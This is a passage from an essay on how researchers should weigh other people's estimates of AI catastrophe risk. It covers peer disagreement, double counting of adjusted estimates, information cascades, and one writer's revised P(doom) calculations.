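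Elga had proposed a similar exemption in 2010. Christensen objects to exemptions of this kind because philosophers arrive at theories of disagreement by the same sort of thinking that makes them unreliable elsewhere. In his example, a modest student meets more experienced philosophers who hold that a rational person ignores evidence of their own fallibility. She defers to them about rationality, so she now thinks her modest beliefs are probably irrational, but she keeps them.

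Christensen thinks this can be perfectly rational, even though it sounds confused. If you learn that you did a calculation while short of oxygen, you should lose confidence in the answer, because people in that state often become sure of wrong answers. But you may learn nothing about whether a belief is wrong from the fact that it fails to satisfy somebody's theory of rationality. The student has been told that her beliefs lack "authenticity", which has no bearing on whether they are true.

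Lewis's exemption is arbitrary, as he more or less admits, and Christensen's solution is better. It lets the researcher doubt every proposed theory of disagreement and still lower her estimate in response to evidence that people like her often get such questions wrong.

### Yudkowsky's case against modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this kind of reasoning does real damage. His short book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out within weeks of Lewis's essay, is about when people should expect to do something unusually well. A 2017 review of the book describes the modesty Yudkowsky argues against as "reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person". Lewis's modesty is more demanding in one way, since he would have even people who know better than average defer to experts.

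Yudkowsky wants people to look at incentives. An amateur who thinks a share price is wrong should be suspicious of the thought, because professionals could make a fortune by spotting the same mistake, and their trades would correct the price. But nobody gets rich by correcting a central bank. Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Bank of Japan. He had sided with economists who blogged, against the bank's officials, in judging its monetary policy much too tight. The officials had little to gain personally from changing course, so their expertise was weaker evidence than it seemed. In the last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, he rejects immodesty as well as modesty. He thinks both are bad rules of thumb because people who use them to correct a real problem are liable to overcorrect, and that it is better to study the details of the task.

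Lewis accepts that whole groups of experts can go wrong, but he asks the dissenter, "How are you better?" Even a badly biased expert may be more reliable than an outsider. For example, a drug company wants favourable trial results, but it gets them more easily if the drug works. Amateurs may also share the experts' bias while lacking their knowledge. If one group of experts is hopeless, another group may still know more than the dissenter.

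Lewis also considers the track records of people admired as "correct contrarians". They seem to him like venture capitalists, in that their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict, but most of those guesses still fail. Some of these people may just have been lucky. When a good contrarian attacks a consensus, Lewis thinks one should become less confident in the consensus without adopting the contrarian's view. He gives no figures for anyone's record, so the comparison rests on his impression of the people he has followed.

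Even if he is right, the consequences for AI risk aren't especially reassuring. Suppose that most experts say 5%, that a contrarian says 95%, and that contrarians of this quality turn out to be right one time in five. Giving the contrarian 20% of the weight yields

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.23$$

The contrarian is probably wrong, and the modest estimate is still more than four times what most experts say.

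Like Huang and Hinton, machine learning researchers and people who work full-time on AI risk each have a stake in their own answer, and neither group gets quick feedback from the world. Under Yudkowsky's test, that is a reason to trust both groups less as authorities, but it doesn't show that an individual who ignores them would do better.

### Who counts as a peer on AI risk

All of these arguments depend on the researcher being able to tell who her peers are. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems work, but many have given little thought to how one could cause a catastrophe. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have thought about this a great deal, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters have excellent records on questions that resolve within a few years, and they tend to give much lower estimates. The staff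 of AI laboratories see new systems first, but they have a financial interest in building more.

If she gives half the weight to the machine learning researchers whose median answer in the large survey was 5%, her estimate falls from 40% to 22.5%. If she instead gives half the weight to some alignment researchers who average 60%, it rises to 50%.

Lewis discusses two cases much like this one. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project, who were the right experts to consult, would have said the opposite. In the second case, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who have spent the longest on the arguments, believe in God. Lewis mostly discounts the specialists' view because believers are more likely to take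 up the subject. His own credence in God's existence is about 0.1.

Alignment researchers could resemble the physicists, because they know about a danger that neighbouring experts have hardly studied, or the philosophers of religion, because they entered the field believing in it. A reader raised AI risk as an objection to Lewis, saying that the AI researchers he had heard from gave such weak arguments that he didn't feel obliged to count them as peers. Lewis replied that one would have to weigh who had what expertise, but that he was content to move towards the more sceptical AI researchers even if their arguments didn't seem to warrant it.

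Elga would probably be less strict with this reader. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights, and withholding treatment from terminally ill infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth has been wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about this one. Beth is clever and well informed, but Ann doesn't count her as a peer, so the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to change her credence. If Beth had been wrong often enough, her disagreement should even make Ann more confident.

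Disputes about AI risk are tied to other disagreements in the same way. Someone who says 40% and someone who says 1% usually also disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether capable systems will pursue goals of their own, and whether developers will notice problems in time. Each can use the other's answers on those points as a reason not to defer. Elga welcomes this because it lets people keep their convictions. But it also means that people will mostly count as peers those who already agree with them, so two camps could follow the equal weight view for decades without getting any closer to agreement.

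Lewis suggests ways to choose between the groups that rely less on the disputed question. One is to look at whether people move from one group to the other, and whether those who learn what both sides know tend to end up on the same side. If a group hasn't heard some argument, one can estimate how much it would change its members' minds, then discount that estimate because people overrate their favourite arguments. If the members have heard the argument and weren't persuaded, it can't be as decisive as it seems. A student fresh from an introductory economics course may think she has refuted the minimum wage, but professional economists took that course too and are still divided.

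These checks reintroduce the researcher's own judgement, since she has to decide what each group knows and how biased it is. Lewis admits that the exercise starts to look like inside-view reasoning. An all-things-considered credence about AI risk therefore partly reflects the researcher's own views, even when she tries hard to defer.

### Ben Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as all but certain. The essay frightened readers, and Ben Garfinkel thought many were reacting to who had written it, since it contained few new arguments. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

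Garfinkel's evidence was Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing a program that would improve itself and transform the world without needing much computing power. AI progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He wrote the essay before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't include any later evidence for either side.

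Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that the people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. He thought it more telling that the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk, had moved strongly in Yudkowsky's direction over a decade. Lewis recommends looking for this sort of movement, but Garfinkel notes that many people in the field had also moved away from the idea of a sudden takeoff, which Yudkowsky's early arguments relied on.

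Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and having accurate credences are different abilities. The first person to take a theory seriously may be too attached to it, or may have accepted it early because they were overconfident. Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't done enough to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against Yudkowsky's long experience, which left his main conclusion under-supported. He stood by his claim that Yudkowsky's record suggests a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

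Garfinkel's examples from Yudkowsky's record are good evidence that a listener should discount Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they don't show by how much, because Garfinkel didn't search anyone else's record in the same way. Ngo identified another problem with comparing records. People who state their own impressions will look more reckless than people who have already adjusted for what everyone else thinks, even if their judgement is just as good.

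Ngo also questioned whether the exact credence matters much. He would rather work out what each serious worldview recommends and then find a compromise between the recommendations. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that some decisions depend heavily on the number. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at 99.99%. At that probability, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in one possible future out of 10,000, compared with half of them if the probability is 50%. A donor choosing between the two causes has to settle on a probability, and so has to decide whom to believe.

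### Deference can raise an estimate

Garfinkel worried about people whose estimates had risen because they deferred. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, and thought newcomers who trusted Yudkowsky had become more frightened than they needed to be. He would have preferred them to give weight to the average view of smart people who had studied the problem, though he suspected that this group also tended to overestimate the risk, because of who chooses to join it.

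If someone's own reasoning leads to 1% and they give 10% of the weight to people who say 40%, they end up at 4.9%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described reaching about 5% in a roughly similar way. They partly "defer at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and have high estimates. They read those people's arguments, find them fairly persuasive, and reach a middling-to-high probability, then lower it because they worry about social pressure and one-sided selection of arguments in that community. Some of this is ordinary persuasion, which belongs in an independent impression. But the commenter also expected deference to raise the estimates of people in their position, even after the discount.

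The commenter warned that if listeners routinely halve what they hear, someone who wants them to believe 40% has to say 80%. Another reader doubted that anyone was exaggerating for this reason, and suspected that people just say 5% when they can't rule something out. That reader asked why the commenter had chosen 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000.

If honest adjustment can raise or lower a risk estimate, a researcher should be suspicious when hers always lowers it. If she defers to superforecasters because of their track record but finds reasons to ignore every alignment researcher who is more worried than she is, she may be choosing her peers by the answers they give. The same applies to a researcher who adjusts only towards people who are more worried than she is.

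Adjustments for other people's views sometimes cancel out. In the exchange with Shah, Ngo said that his own reasoning led him to put perhaps 15 or 20% credence in Yudkowsky's worldview. He thought his all-things-considered figure was about the same, because deferring to Yudkowsky raised it and deferring to everyone who thinks Yudkowsky is totally wrong lowered it again.

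## How adjusted estimates are counted twice when others rely on them

A researcher who accepts Lewis's case for modesty will believe something closer to 25% than to 40%. But Lewis thinks a person's unadjusted view is usually "the most helpful credence to publicly report", and that the adjusted one is usually for private use.

He explains why by adding a third person to the oak tree example. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice follows Lewis's advice and moves to 0.6, while Adam stays where he is. Charlie then looks at the tree and comes to 0.4 on his own. The three people's own views average 0.53. But Charlie hears 0.8 from Adam and 0.6 from Beatrice, and averaging those with his own 0.4 gives him 0.6. Because Beatrice's 0.6 weights Adam's view and her own equally, Charlie has counted Adam's view one and a half times and Beatrice's own view only half a time.

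The same thing can happen with AI risk. Suppose three equally reliable researchers have independent impressions of 5%, 40% and 40%. The first reports 5%. The second averages this with her own 40% and reports 22.5%. The third averages 5%, 22.5% and his own 40%, and also gets 22.5%. The correct average is 28.3%. To listeners, the third researcher seems to have confirmed the second one's figure.

More researchers don't help. If everyone who joins later also has an impression of 40% and follows the same rule, this is what happens:

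| Order of speaking | Independent impression | Announced estimate | Correct average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 3rd | 40% | 22.5% | 28.3% |
| 4th | 40% | 22.5% | 31.3% |
| 10th | 40% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| 100th | 40% | 22.5% | 39.7% |

Suppose 100 people announce risk estimates in turn, and everyone after the first speaker personally estimates the risk at 40%. The first speaker announces a different figure, and each later speaker announces the average of their own estimate and all earlier announcements, weighted equally. The first speaker's estimate then has half the weight in every later announcement, because the announcements being averaged already include it. Nobody announces 40%, even though 99 people believe it and all of them are sincere and calculate their averages correctly.

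The distortion gives extra weight to the estimates of people who speak early, whether those estimates are high or low. If the three researchers had spoken in the order 40%, 5%, 40%, the third would have arrived at 34.2%, which is too high.

Double counting can happen between two people in a single conversation. *EA Concepts*, a draft reference entry that recommends sharing impressions first, describes two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60% and tells Max, who had thought 80% and now moves to 70%. Aaron then asks what Max thinks, hears 70%, and moves to 65%. Both averaged their own estimate with the one they heard, but they reached different answers because Max's 70% already included Aaron's estimate.

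Aaron could have fixed this by asking Max how he got to 70%. Once he knew Max had averaged their estimates, he could have doubled 70, subtracted his own 60, and recovered Max's original 80. The third AI researcher could recover the second one's 40% in the same way. An adjusted estimate leads to double counting when listeners mistake it for an unadjusted one or, as with Hinton's 10 to 20%, don't know whose views went into it.

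### How many opinions there really are

A reader commenting on Lewis's essay compared the problem to herding in political polls, where polling firms move their results towards one another's and the average of the polls becomes less accurate. Lewis agreed that double counting was a real difficulty, but thought the harm was fairly small in practice because most people outside his circle are not modest at all, and because he mainly had in mind weighing large groups of experts.

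Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who quote a date for very capable AI had worked one out themselves. They might all be updating on one another as if each had worked one out independently, when everything they knew about the date came from the same ten or so people. Clarke thought conversations about P(doom) could have the same problem. Someone who mistakes ten independent estimates for a hundred will trust their average far too much.

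Clarke ran a survey to investigate this suspicion. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject. The answer "myself" counts somewhat against the suspicion, though people who answer a survey about deference have probably thought about it more than most.

One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying it. He found a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the dozen people together were still only one piece of evidence, and they would have sounded just as confident if Hassabis had been wrong.

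Another commenter doubted that publishing impressions would solve this. When someone gives technical reasons for a forecast, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when they are deferring to the speaker. If so, an "independent" impression already reflects other people's opinions, and the person who holds it can't tell how much. It probably still reflects those opinions less than an adjusted estimate does.

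### Information cascades

In the table, every researcher's impression still affects what she announces. Economists have studied a worse case, in which people's own information stops affecting what they do. In 1992 Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, published models of people who decide one after another and see what earlier people chose but not why. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work and defines an information cascade as a situation in which the best choice for a person, or for several people in a row, does not depend on their own private information.

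Their simplest example applies easily to AI. Suppose a planned AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each person gets a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They take turns saying "dangerous" or "safe", and each wants to be right.

Ann goes first. Her clue points to danger, so she says "dangerous", and everyone can tell what her clue was. If Bob's clue also points to danger, he agrees. If it points to safety, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "dangerous".

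Carol's clue points to safety. She knows that Ann's pointed to danger and that Bob's probably did. If the system is dangerous, Bob would agree with Ann 85% of the time (70% from his clue, and half of the remaining 30% from the coin). If it is safe, he would agree with her 65% of the time. Carol's probability that the system is dangerous is therefore

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.65 \times 0.7} \approx 0.57$$

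She therefore says "dangerous" even though her own clue points the other way. She would have said the same if her clue had pointed to danger, so Dan, who is next, learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people may say "dangerous" based on one clue and part of another.

With clues this accurate, there is a 79% chance that Ann and Bob agree and that Carol is already in a cascade. If *p* is the accuracy of a clue, the probability that the eventual cascade is correct is

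$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

For *p* = 0.7 this is about 75%. Each person alone would have been right 70% of the time, and a large group that shared its clues would almost always be right.

A slightly better expert can make a group less accurate. If Ann's clue were right 71% of the time and everyone knew it, Bob and everyone after him would follow her whatever they had seen, so the group would be right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, where judges voted in order from least to most senior. Overconfidence can help too. If Bob wrongly thinks his clue is a little better than Ann's, he never tosses the coin, so Carol learns what he saw. Lewis would rightly tell Bob that his confidence was a mistake, but the people after him would do better because of it.

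Cascades are also fragile, because everyone in a cascade knows how little evidence it rests on. One new piece of public evidence, no better than a single person's clue, can be enough to break the cascade.

Probabilities carry more information than a choice between two words. If Ann had said 70%, Bob would have said 84% or 50%, depending on his clue. Both are adjusted estimates, but Carol could have worked out his clue from either one if she knew the order of speaking and how he updated. When people can choose from a continuous range, cascades usually don't form. Banerjee's model is an exception because only an exactly right answer earns anything, so copying someone who might be exactly right is better than being slightly off.

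However, a range of possible answers helps only if people use it. Suppose they can answer only 0%, 50% or 100%, and the penalty is the squared error. If Ann's clue is right 70% of the time, she expects a penalty of 0.30 if she follows it and 0.25 if she says 50%. She therefore says 50% whatever her clue was, and so does everyone after her. Five evenly spaced options work much better than three at this level of accuracy, but when clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options do no better than three.

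P(doom) figures tend to be round numbers based on weak evidence, so readers may learn less from them about what each person knows than a numerical estimate would suggest. Many actions people take on AI risk, such as signing an open letter or choosing a career, are yes-or-no decisions anyway. *Independent impressions* gave avoiding information cascades as one reason to report unadjusted views.

### A crowd that guesses the weight of a cow

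The commenter who ran a simulation under Lewis's essay wanted to know how much deference is too much. Members of a crowd guess a cow's weight one after another. Each has a noisy observation of their own, centred on the true weight, and announces

$$\text{guess} = D \times \text{crowd average} + (1-D) \times \text{own observation}$$

where *D* is the rate of deference. As *D* rises, the crowd takes longer to reach the right answer. This isn't a cascade, because the crowd gets there eventually unless *D* is 100%, but "eventually" can be a long time. The formula implies that after a hundred guesses, the first person's observation still makes up about 11% of the crowd average if *D* is 50%, and about 39% if *D* is 78%. With no deference it would be 1%.

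The commenter mentioned 78% because individual guesses were most accurate when people deferred at about that rate. When the rest of the crowd deferred less than that, one person could do better still by copying the crowd average outright. The commenter compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing what harms the group if everyone does it. Above 78%, copying outright no longer helped because the crowd average had become too inaccurate.

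The figure depends on the set-up. It fell to about 65% when the penalty was the squared error, and to about 45% when people saw the crowd average only imprecisely. The commenter had not published the simulations, and real estimates of AI risk may share a bias that averaging can't remove. But the conflict between individual and group accuracy doesn't depend on the precise number. The commenter concluded that nearly all of the problem would disappear if people could tell independent observations from deferential guesses. Everyone could then average the observations and act on the result.

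### An experiment with expert information

People in these models follow formulas. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) tested how real people use an expert's opinion. At the University of Edinburgh, volunteers in committees of seven or fifteen voted on whether a prize was in a blue or a yellow box. Each member received a private clue that was right 65% of the time. In some committees, the members also shared a public clue, which was right 70% of the time and represented an expert's opinion. They voted simultaneously, the majority decided, and everyone earned the same reward for a correct decision. They played sixty rounds and learned the right answer after each.

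The expert was only slightly more accurate than any one member and much less accurate than the members together. If all members had voted according to their private clues, the majority would have been right about 80% of the time in committees of seven and 89% in committees of fifteen. When the two clues conflicted, the best strategy was to follow the private one 94% of the time in the small committees and 97% in the large ones. The volunteers did so 35% and 31% of the time, and they hardly changed over the sixty rounds.

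Every decision by the fifteen-person committees with an expert matched the expert's clue, so they were right as often as the expert, 70.0% of the time. Fifteen-person committees without an expert were right 82.8% of the time. In the seven-person committees, the expert made no statistically significant difference, partly because members of committees without an expert quite often voted against their own clue for no good reason.

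To find the cause, Kawamura and Vlaseros lowered the public clue's accuracy to 60%, below that of the private ones. People then followed their own clue in 82% of conflicts, so they were not just coordinating on whatever everyone could see. The researchers also asked some of the fifteen-person committees whether a computer should vote for them using all fifteen private clues or only the expert's. Of the 45 people asked after playing with the 70% expert, 27 chose the expert, apparently not realising how accurate fifteen mediocre clues are when combined. Those who did realise this still voted with the expert more often than not when the clues conflicted, and few of them expected the majority to realise it.

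*EA Concepts* lists an earlier version of this study as further reading, but the study doesn't test the advice *EA Concepts* gives. Nobody in the experiment reported an impression or an adjusted credence. The expert's clue was independent of the members' clues, and it still overrode them. Publishing independent impressions would therefore not be enough if the speaker is well known and listeners drop their own views when they hear hers. If her figure is also an average of what some of those listeners already think, they give up their own information and learn little that is new.

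### People who act on one estimate

The listeners so far have all had several estimates to combine, but a minister with one scientific adviser, or a voter who hears one interview, has only one. Suppose the minister hears from one randomly chosen member of the three researchers, whose impressions are 5%, 40% and 40%, and believes what he is told. If the researchers report their impressions, his estimate will differ from the group's mean of 28.3% by about 16 percentage points on average. If they have compared impressions beforehand and each reports the adjusted figure, he will hear 28.3% whichever of them he asks, and Lewis's own argument implies that he should act on that number.

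Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who defends his own theories in macroeconomics because the profession needs people to reach conclusions independently. But Sumner doesn't think he should impose them, writing, "If we are made dictator, we should implement the consensus view". An adviser whose advice a minister will simply follow is in a similar position. Michael Plant made a related point under *Independent impressions*. If his doctor tells him to take something for a minor ailment, he sees no point in checking the doctor's reasoning. Advice that reflects what other doctors know would serve such a patient better than a private theory that most of them reject.

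Publicity may strengthen the case for adjusting. Suppose researchers' impressions range from 1% to 80% and average 20%. A newspaper that quotes the most alarming one will report 80%. If every researcher had first moved halfway to the average, it would report 50%. The same adjustment would raise the lowest figure available to a newspaper that wanted to dismiss the subject from 1% to 10.5%. Reporting impressions works well for readers who see all of them, but badly for those who see only the one that made the best headline.

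If the minister hears only adjusted figures, he also doesn't learn how much the researchers disagree. All three will tell him 28.3% if he asks, and he may think the question is settled even though their own conclusions ranged from 5% to 40%. The average might be all he needs for a decision he has to make today. But if he is deciding whether to pay for more research, he needs to know about the disagreement, because it is a good reason to fund that research.

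A public statement usually reaches both people who will hear no other estimate and people who will combine it with others. A researcher might give a figure to radio listeners, and a colleague might then read the transcript and average it with six more. Hinton gave both numbers to METR, whose staff could use an unadjusted one, and only the lower range to radio listeners. These choices roughly suited his audiences, whether or not he planned it. But people share recordings and articles, so each figure also reached people it didn't suit.

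### Whether to give both numbers

The obvious answer is to report both figures, as Lewis does when he writes that by his lights the credence is 0.8 but that his actual credence is 0.6. In a comment on his essay, Claire Zabel ranked reporting both first, the unadjusted figure alone second, and the adjusted figure alone last. She worried that calls for modesty would push people towards reporting only the adjusted figure, and Lewis agreed that this was a risk. Her ranking is right for researchers who read one another's work, but for the minister with one adviser, the adjusted figure alone is better than the unadjusted one alone.

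Newspapers can misreport forecasts even when a group publishes both kinds of number. The group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of very capable AI, publishes both the results of its forecasting model and its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts. It uses the phrase more loosely than Aird does, to cover any correction to the model's results, including for flaws in the model. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all presented a result calculated from Eli Lifland's assumptions as the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, although the website stated whose assumptions they were. They also compared the year the group had once thought most likely with a new figure of a different kind, so the comparison didn't show how much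 the group's view had changed. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures very prominently.

A sentence with two percentages is easier to report than a website full of dates, so giving both estimates could still work. The example suggests keeping the explanation very short and attaching it to the numbers. A commenter under the forum post *broad timelines* did this in two sentences, giving about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and adding that deferring to other experts wouldn't lengthen the forecast by much. Clarke suggests naming the people one defers to, or admitting that one has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

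The researcher with an impression of 40% could tell a journalist, "My own reasoning gives 40%, but my colleagues say 10%, so I'd plan for about 25%." If the journalist can print only one figure, the researcher can ask for "25%, allowing for her colleagues' lower estimates". A voter can act on that, and another researcher will at least know not to average in the colleagues' 10% again.

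## One writer's change from 3.38% to 17.42%: how much the adjustment decides

A researcher who reports an adjusted figure can also show how she reached it, as Liam Robins has done twice. Robins, who was a mathematics student at George Washington University when he started, put the probability that AI will doom humanity at 3.38% in June 2025 and at 17.42% in August 2026. The estimate from his own reasoning rose only from 37.5% to 42.22%, so nearly all of the increase came from a change in how he adjusted that estimate.

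### The calculation in 2025

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, took the structure of his estimate from Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, who thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone within our lifetimes. Shapira lists eleven claims and argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins merged two of the claims, set aside one about whether such forecasts make sense at all, and gave each of the remaining nine a probability. Eleven days after posting, he raised his headline figure from 2.76% to 3.38%, because he thought AI was less likely to share human interests by default after reading an Anthropic report on misaligned behaviour in AI agents.

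A year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) changed three of the nine probabilities. AGI here means AI that outperforms people at all significant cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than that.

| Claim | June 2025 (revised) | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
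| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| People will spot a misaligned AGI and stop it | 20% | 30% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to take over | 25% | 25% |
| Researchers can align a superintelligence | 20% | 20% |
| Peace will follow if they do | 80% | 80% |
| A misaligned superintelligence will spare people | 1% | 1% |
| **Resulting probability of doom** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |

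Robins calls the bottom row his "inside view". His probabilities imply that about 33 of the 42 percentage points come from a misaligned AI that nobody stops. The other nine come from futures in which AI never turns against people but things still go badly, for example because a dictator controls it.

In 2025 he thought 37.5% was much too high and multiplied it by three numbers. The first was 0.75, because people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. The second was 0.2, because a 2023 study found that sceptical superforecasters put the risk at 0.12% on average. The third was 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials, who know most about the technology, didn't seem alarmed. He reasoned that they weren't suicidal and would "pull the plug" if they expected AI to kill their children.

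$$0.375 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0338$$

Together the three numbers divided his estimate by about eleven. Jason, a commenter under the 2025 post, pointed out that they also ruled out any answer above 9%. Someone certain of doom would have multiplied 100% by the same numbers and reported 9%.

Robins called the numbers Bayes factors, but he multiplied the probability by them instead of the odds. A Bayes factor is how likely a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false, and it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%, which is about one and a half times his headline figure of 3.38%.

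Multiplying all three also treats them as separate evidence. The superforecasters surely knew about failed prophecies and could see that AI companies were carrying on, so their low estimate probably reflected both facts already. Robins counted those facts again, which is the kind of error Lewis warned about with the oak tree.

### From 3% to 8% in one conversation

A few weeks after the revision, Shapira went through the whole calculation with the writer on air in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. Shapira objected to the first factor because people would have seen no extinctions so far whether or not humanity was about to die out in 2027, so their survival isn't evidence for either possibility. Against the second, he cited Samotsvety, a highly regarded forecasting group that had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. Against the third, he read out warnings from former national security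 officials.

Robins raised his three factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which took his estimate from about 3% to about 8%. During the conversation he had also said that he could be argued down from 30% to 20% or even 15% on whether intelligence brings moral goodness, but he left that out of the new total. The whole increase therefore came from giving slightly less weight to other people's lack of concern and to the historical record.

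In the 2026 post, he used 3.38% as his starting point and didn't mention the 8%. Measured from 8%, his estimate had roughly doubled.

### What he dropped in 2026

Robins now says that cutting his estimate more than tenfold was a mistake. He gives two reasons for dropping the factor for failed prophecies. First, most of those prophecies came from cranks and religious zealots, whereas leading AI researchers are warning about their own field. The only earlier case like that he can think of is nuclear weapons. Second, he argues, as Shapira had, that if humans had already gone extinct, nobody would be around to remark on it.

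His first reason is better. The second applies only to predictions of extinction, and many failed predictions were of disasters that would have left plenty of witnesses, such as the mass famines that followers of Thomas Malthus expected. That those famines didn't happen is some evidence that forecasters exaggerate, though it may be weak evidence about forecasters as well informed as Hinton.

He dropped the factor for insiders partly because he had come to find it "incredibly politically naive". Officials can miss a risk, or see it and keep quiet to protect their careers. Developers can believe in the risk and still carry on because they think the benefits justify it, or because they can't stop unless their competitors do. The insiders were also no longer silent. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow development, and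 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly warned of existential threats.

If well-informed people's silence was a reason to lower the estimate, their alarm would seem to be a reason to raise it, or at least to lower it by less. Robins removed the factor without replacing it. That makes sense if he now thinks insiders' public behaviour reveals little about the risk either way, as his first argument suggests, but then their change from silence to alarm shouldn't matter much.

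New events gave Robins more reason to drop the two factors by 2026, but most of the arguments against them were available to him from the beginning. His original post mentioned survivorship bias in brackets and listed several reasons why developers might sincerely be wrong. Within a day, a commenter who said they were a government official told him to disregard officials' silence entirely, because he was vastly overestimating what they knew. Another commenter quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

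He kept an adjustment for superforecasters. In a survey in May and June 2026, by the organisation whose earlier tournament the next section covers, their median estimate of an AI catastrophe was 0.88% by 2050. Robins gave them 60% of the weight and himself 40%:

$$0.88 + 0.4 \times (42.22 - 0.88) = 17.42$$

This is linear pooling. He says he reduced their weight to 60% from 80% in 2025, although in 2025 he used a multiplier of 0.2. That multiplier has almost the same effect as an 80% weight, because multiplying by 0.2 is equivalent to giving 80% of the weight to people who say zero.

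He trusts superforecasters less partly because they earn their reputation on questions that resolve soon, and questions about extinction don't. They also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. He reasons that if they were so wrong about what AI could do, they may be just as wrong about its dangers. This is partly fair. Underestimating the speed of AI progress would make someone too confident about the first claim in his table, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about whether people can keep control of AI.

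If Robins had kept his 2025 factors, his new inside view would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to only 3.8%. Dropping the factors for prophecies and insiders raises it to 8.4%, using the superforecasters' actual figure instead of zero raises it to 9.1%, and cutting their weight from 80% to 60% raises it to 17.4%. Only the first step reflects what he learned about AI itself in a year, and it adds less than half a percentage point. The size of each step depends on the order. Applying the 2026 method to his old inside view gives 15.5%, but even then his new views about AI account for only about two of the fourteen points. Robins also says that most of the increase came from changing the model.

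### The same beliefs with other weights

Robins calls his 60% weight "largely arbitrary" and says he could have pooled logarithmically instead. He looked for an established rule but found none, and when he discussed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he concluded that the choice was mostly a matter of judgement. The table below keeps his inside view at 42.22% and varies the weight, the formula, and whether the superforecasters' figure is the one for 2050 (0.88%) or 2100 (2.4%).

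| Weight on superforecasters | Linear, 2050 | Linear, 2100 | Log-odds, 2050 | Log-odds, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25.7% | 26.3% | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| 60% | **17.4%** | 18.3% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The highest figure is more than twelve times the lowest, and someone with exactly Robins's opinions about AI could report any of these figures without breaking a rule. Changing only the formula lowers his headline estimate from 17.4% to 4.9%, most of the way back to his 2025 figure.

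If the superforecasters had said zero, linear pooling would still have given him 16.9%. That suits his reason for deferring, since he suspects that either he or the superforecasters have made a serious mistake and can't tell which. Log-odds pooling would suit him better if he thought their exact number was informative, but that is hard to believe when nobody has ever had feedback on the question. Linear pooling therefore seems the more defensible formula, though no similar argument supports the weight.

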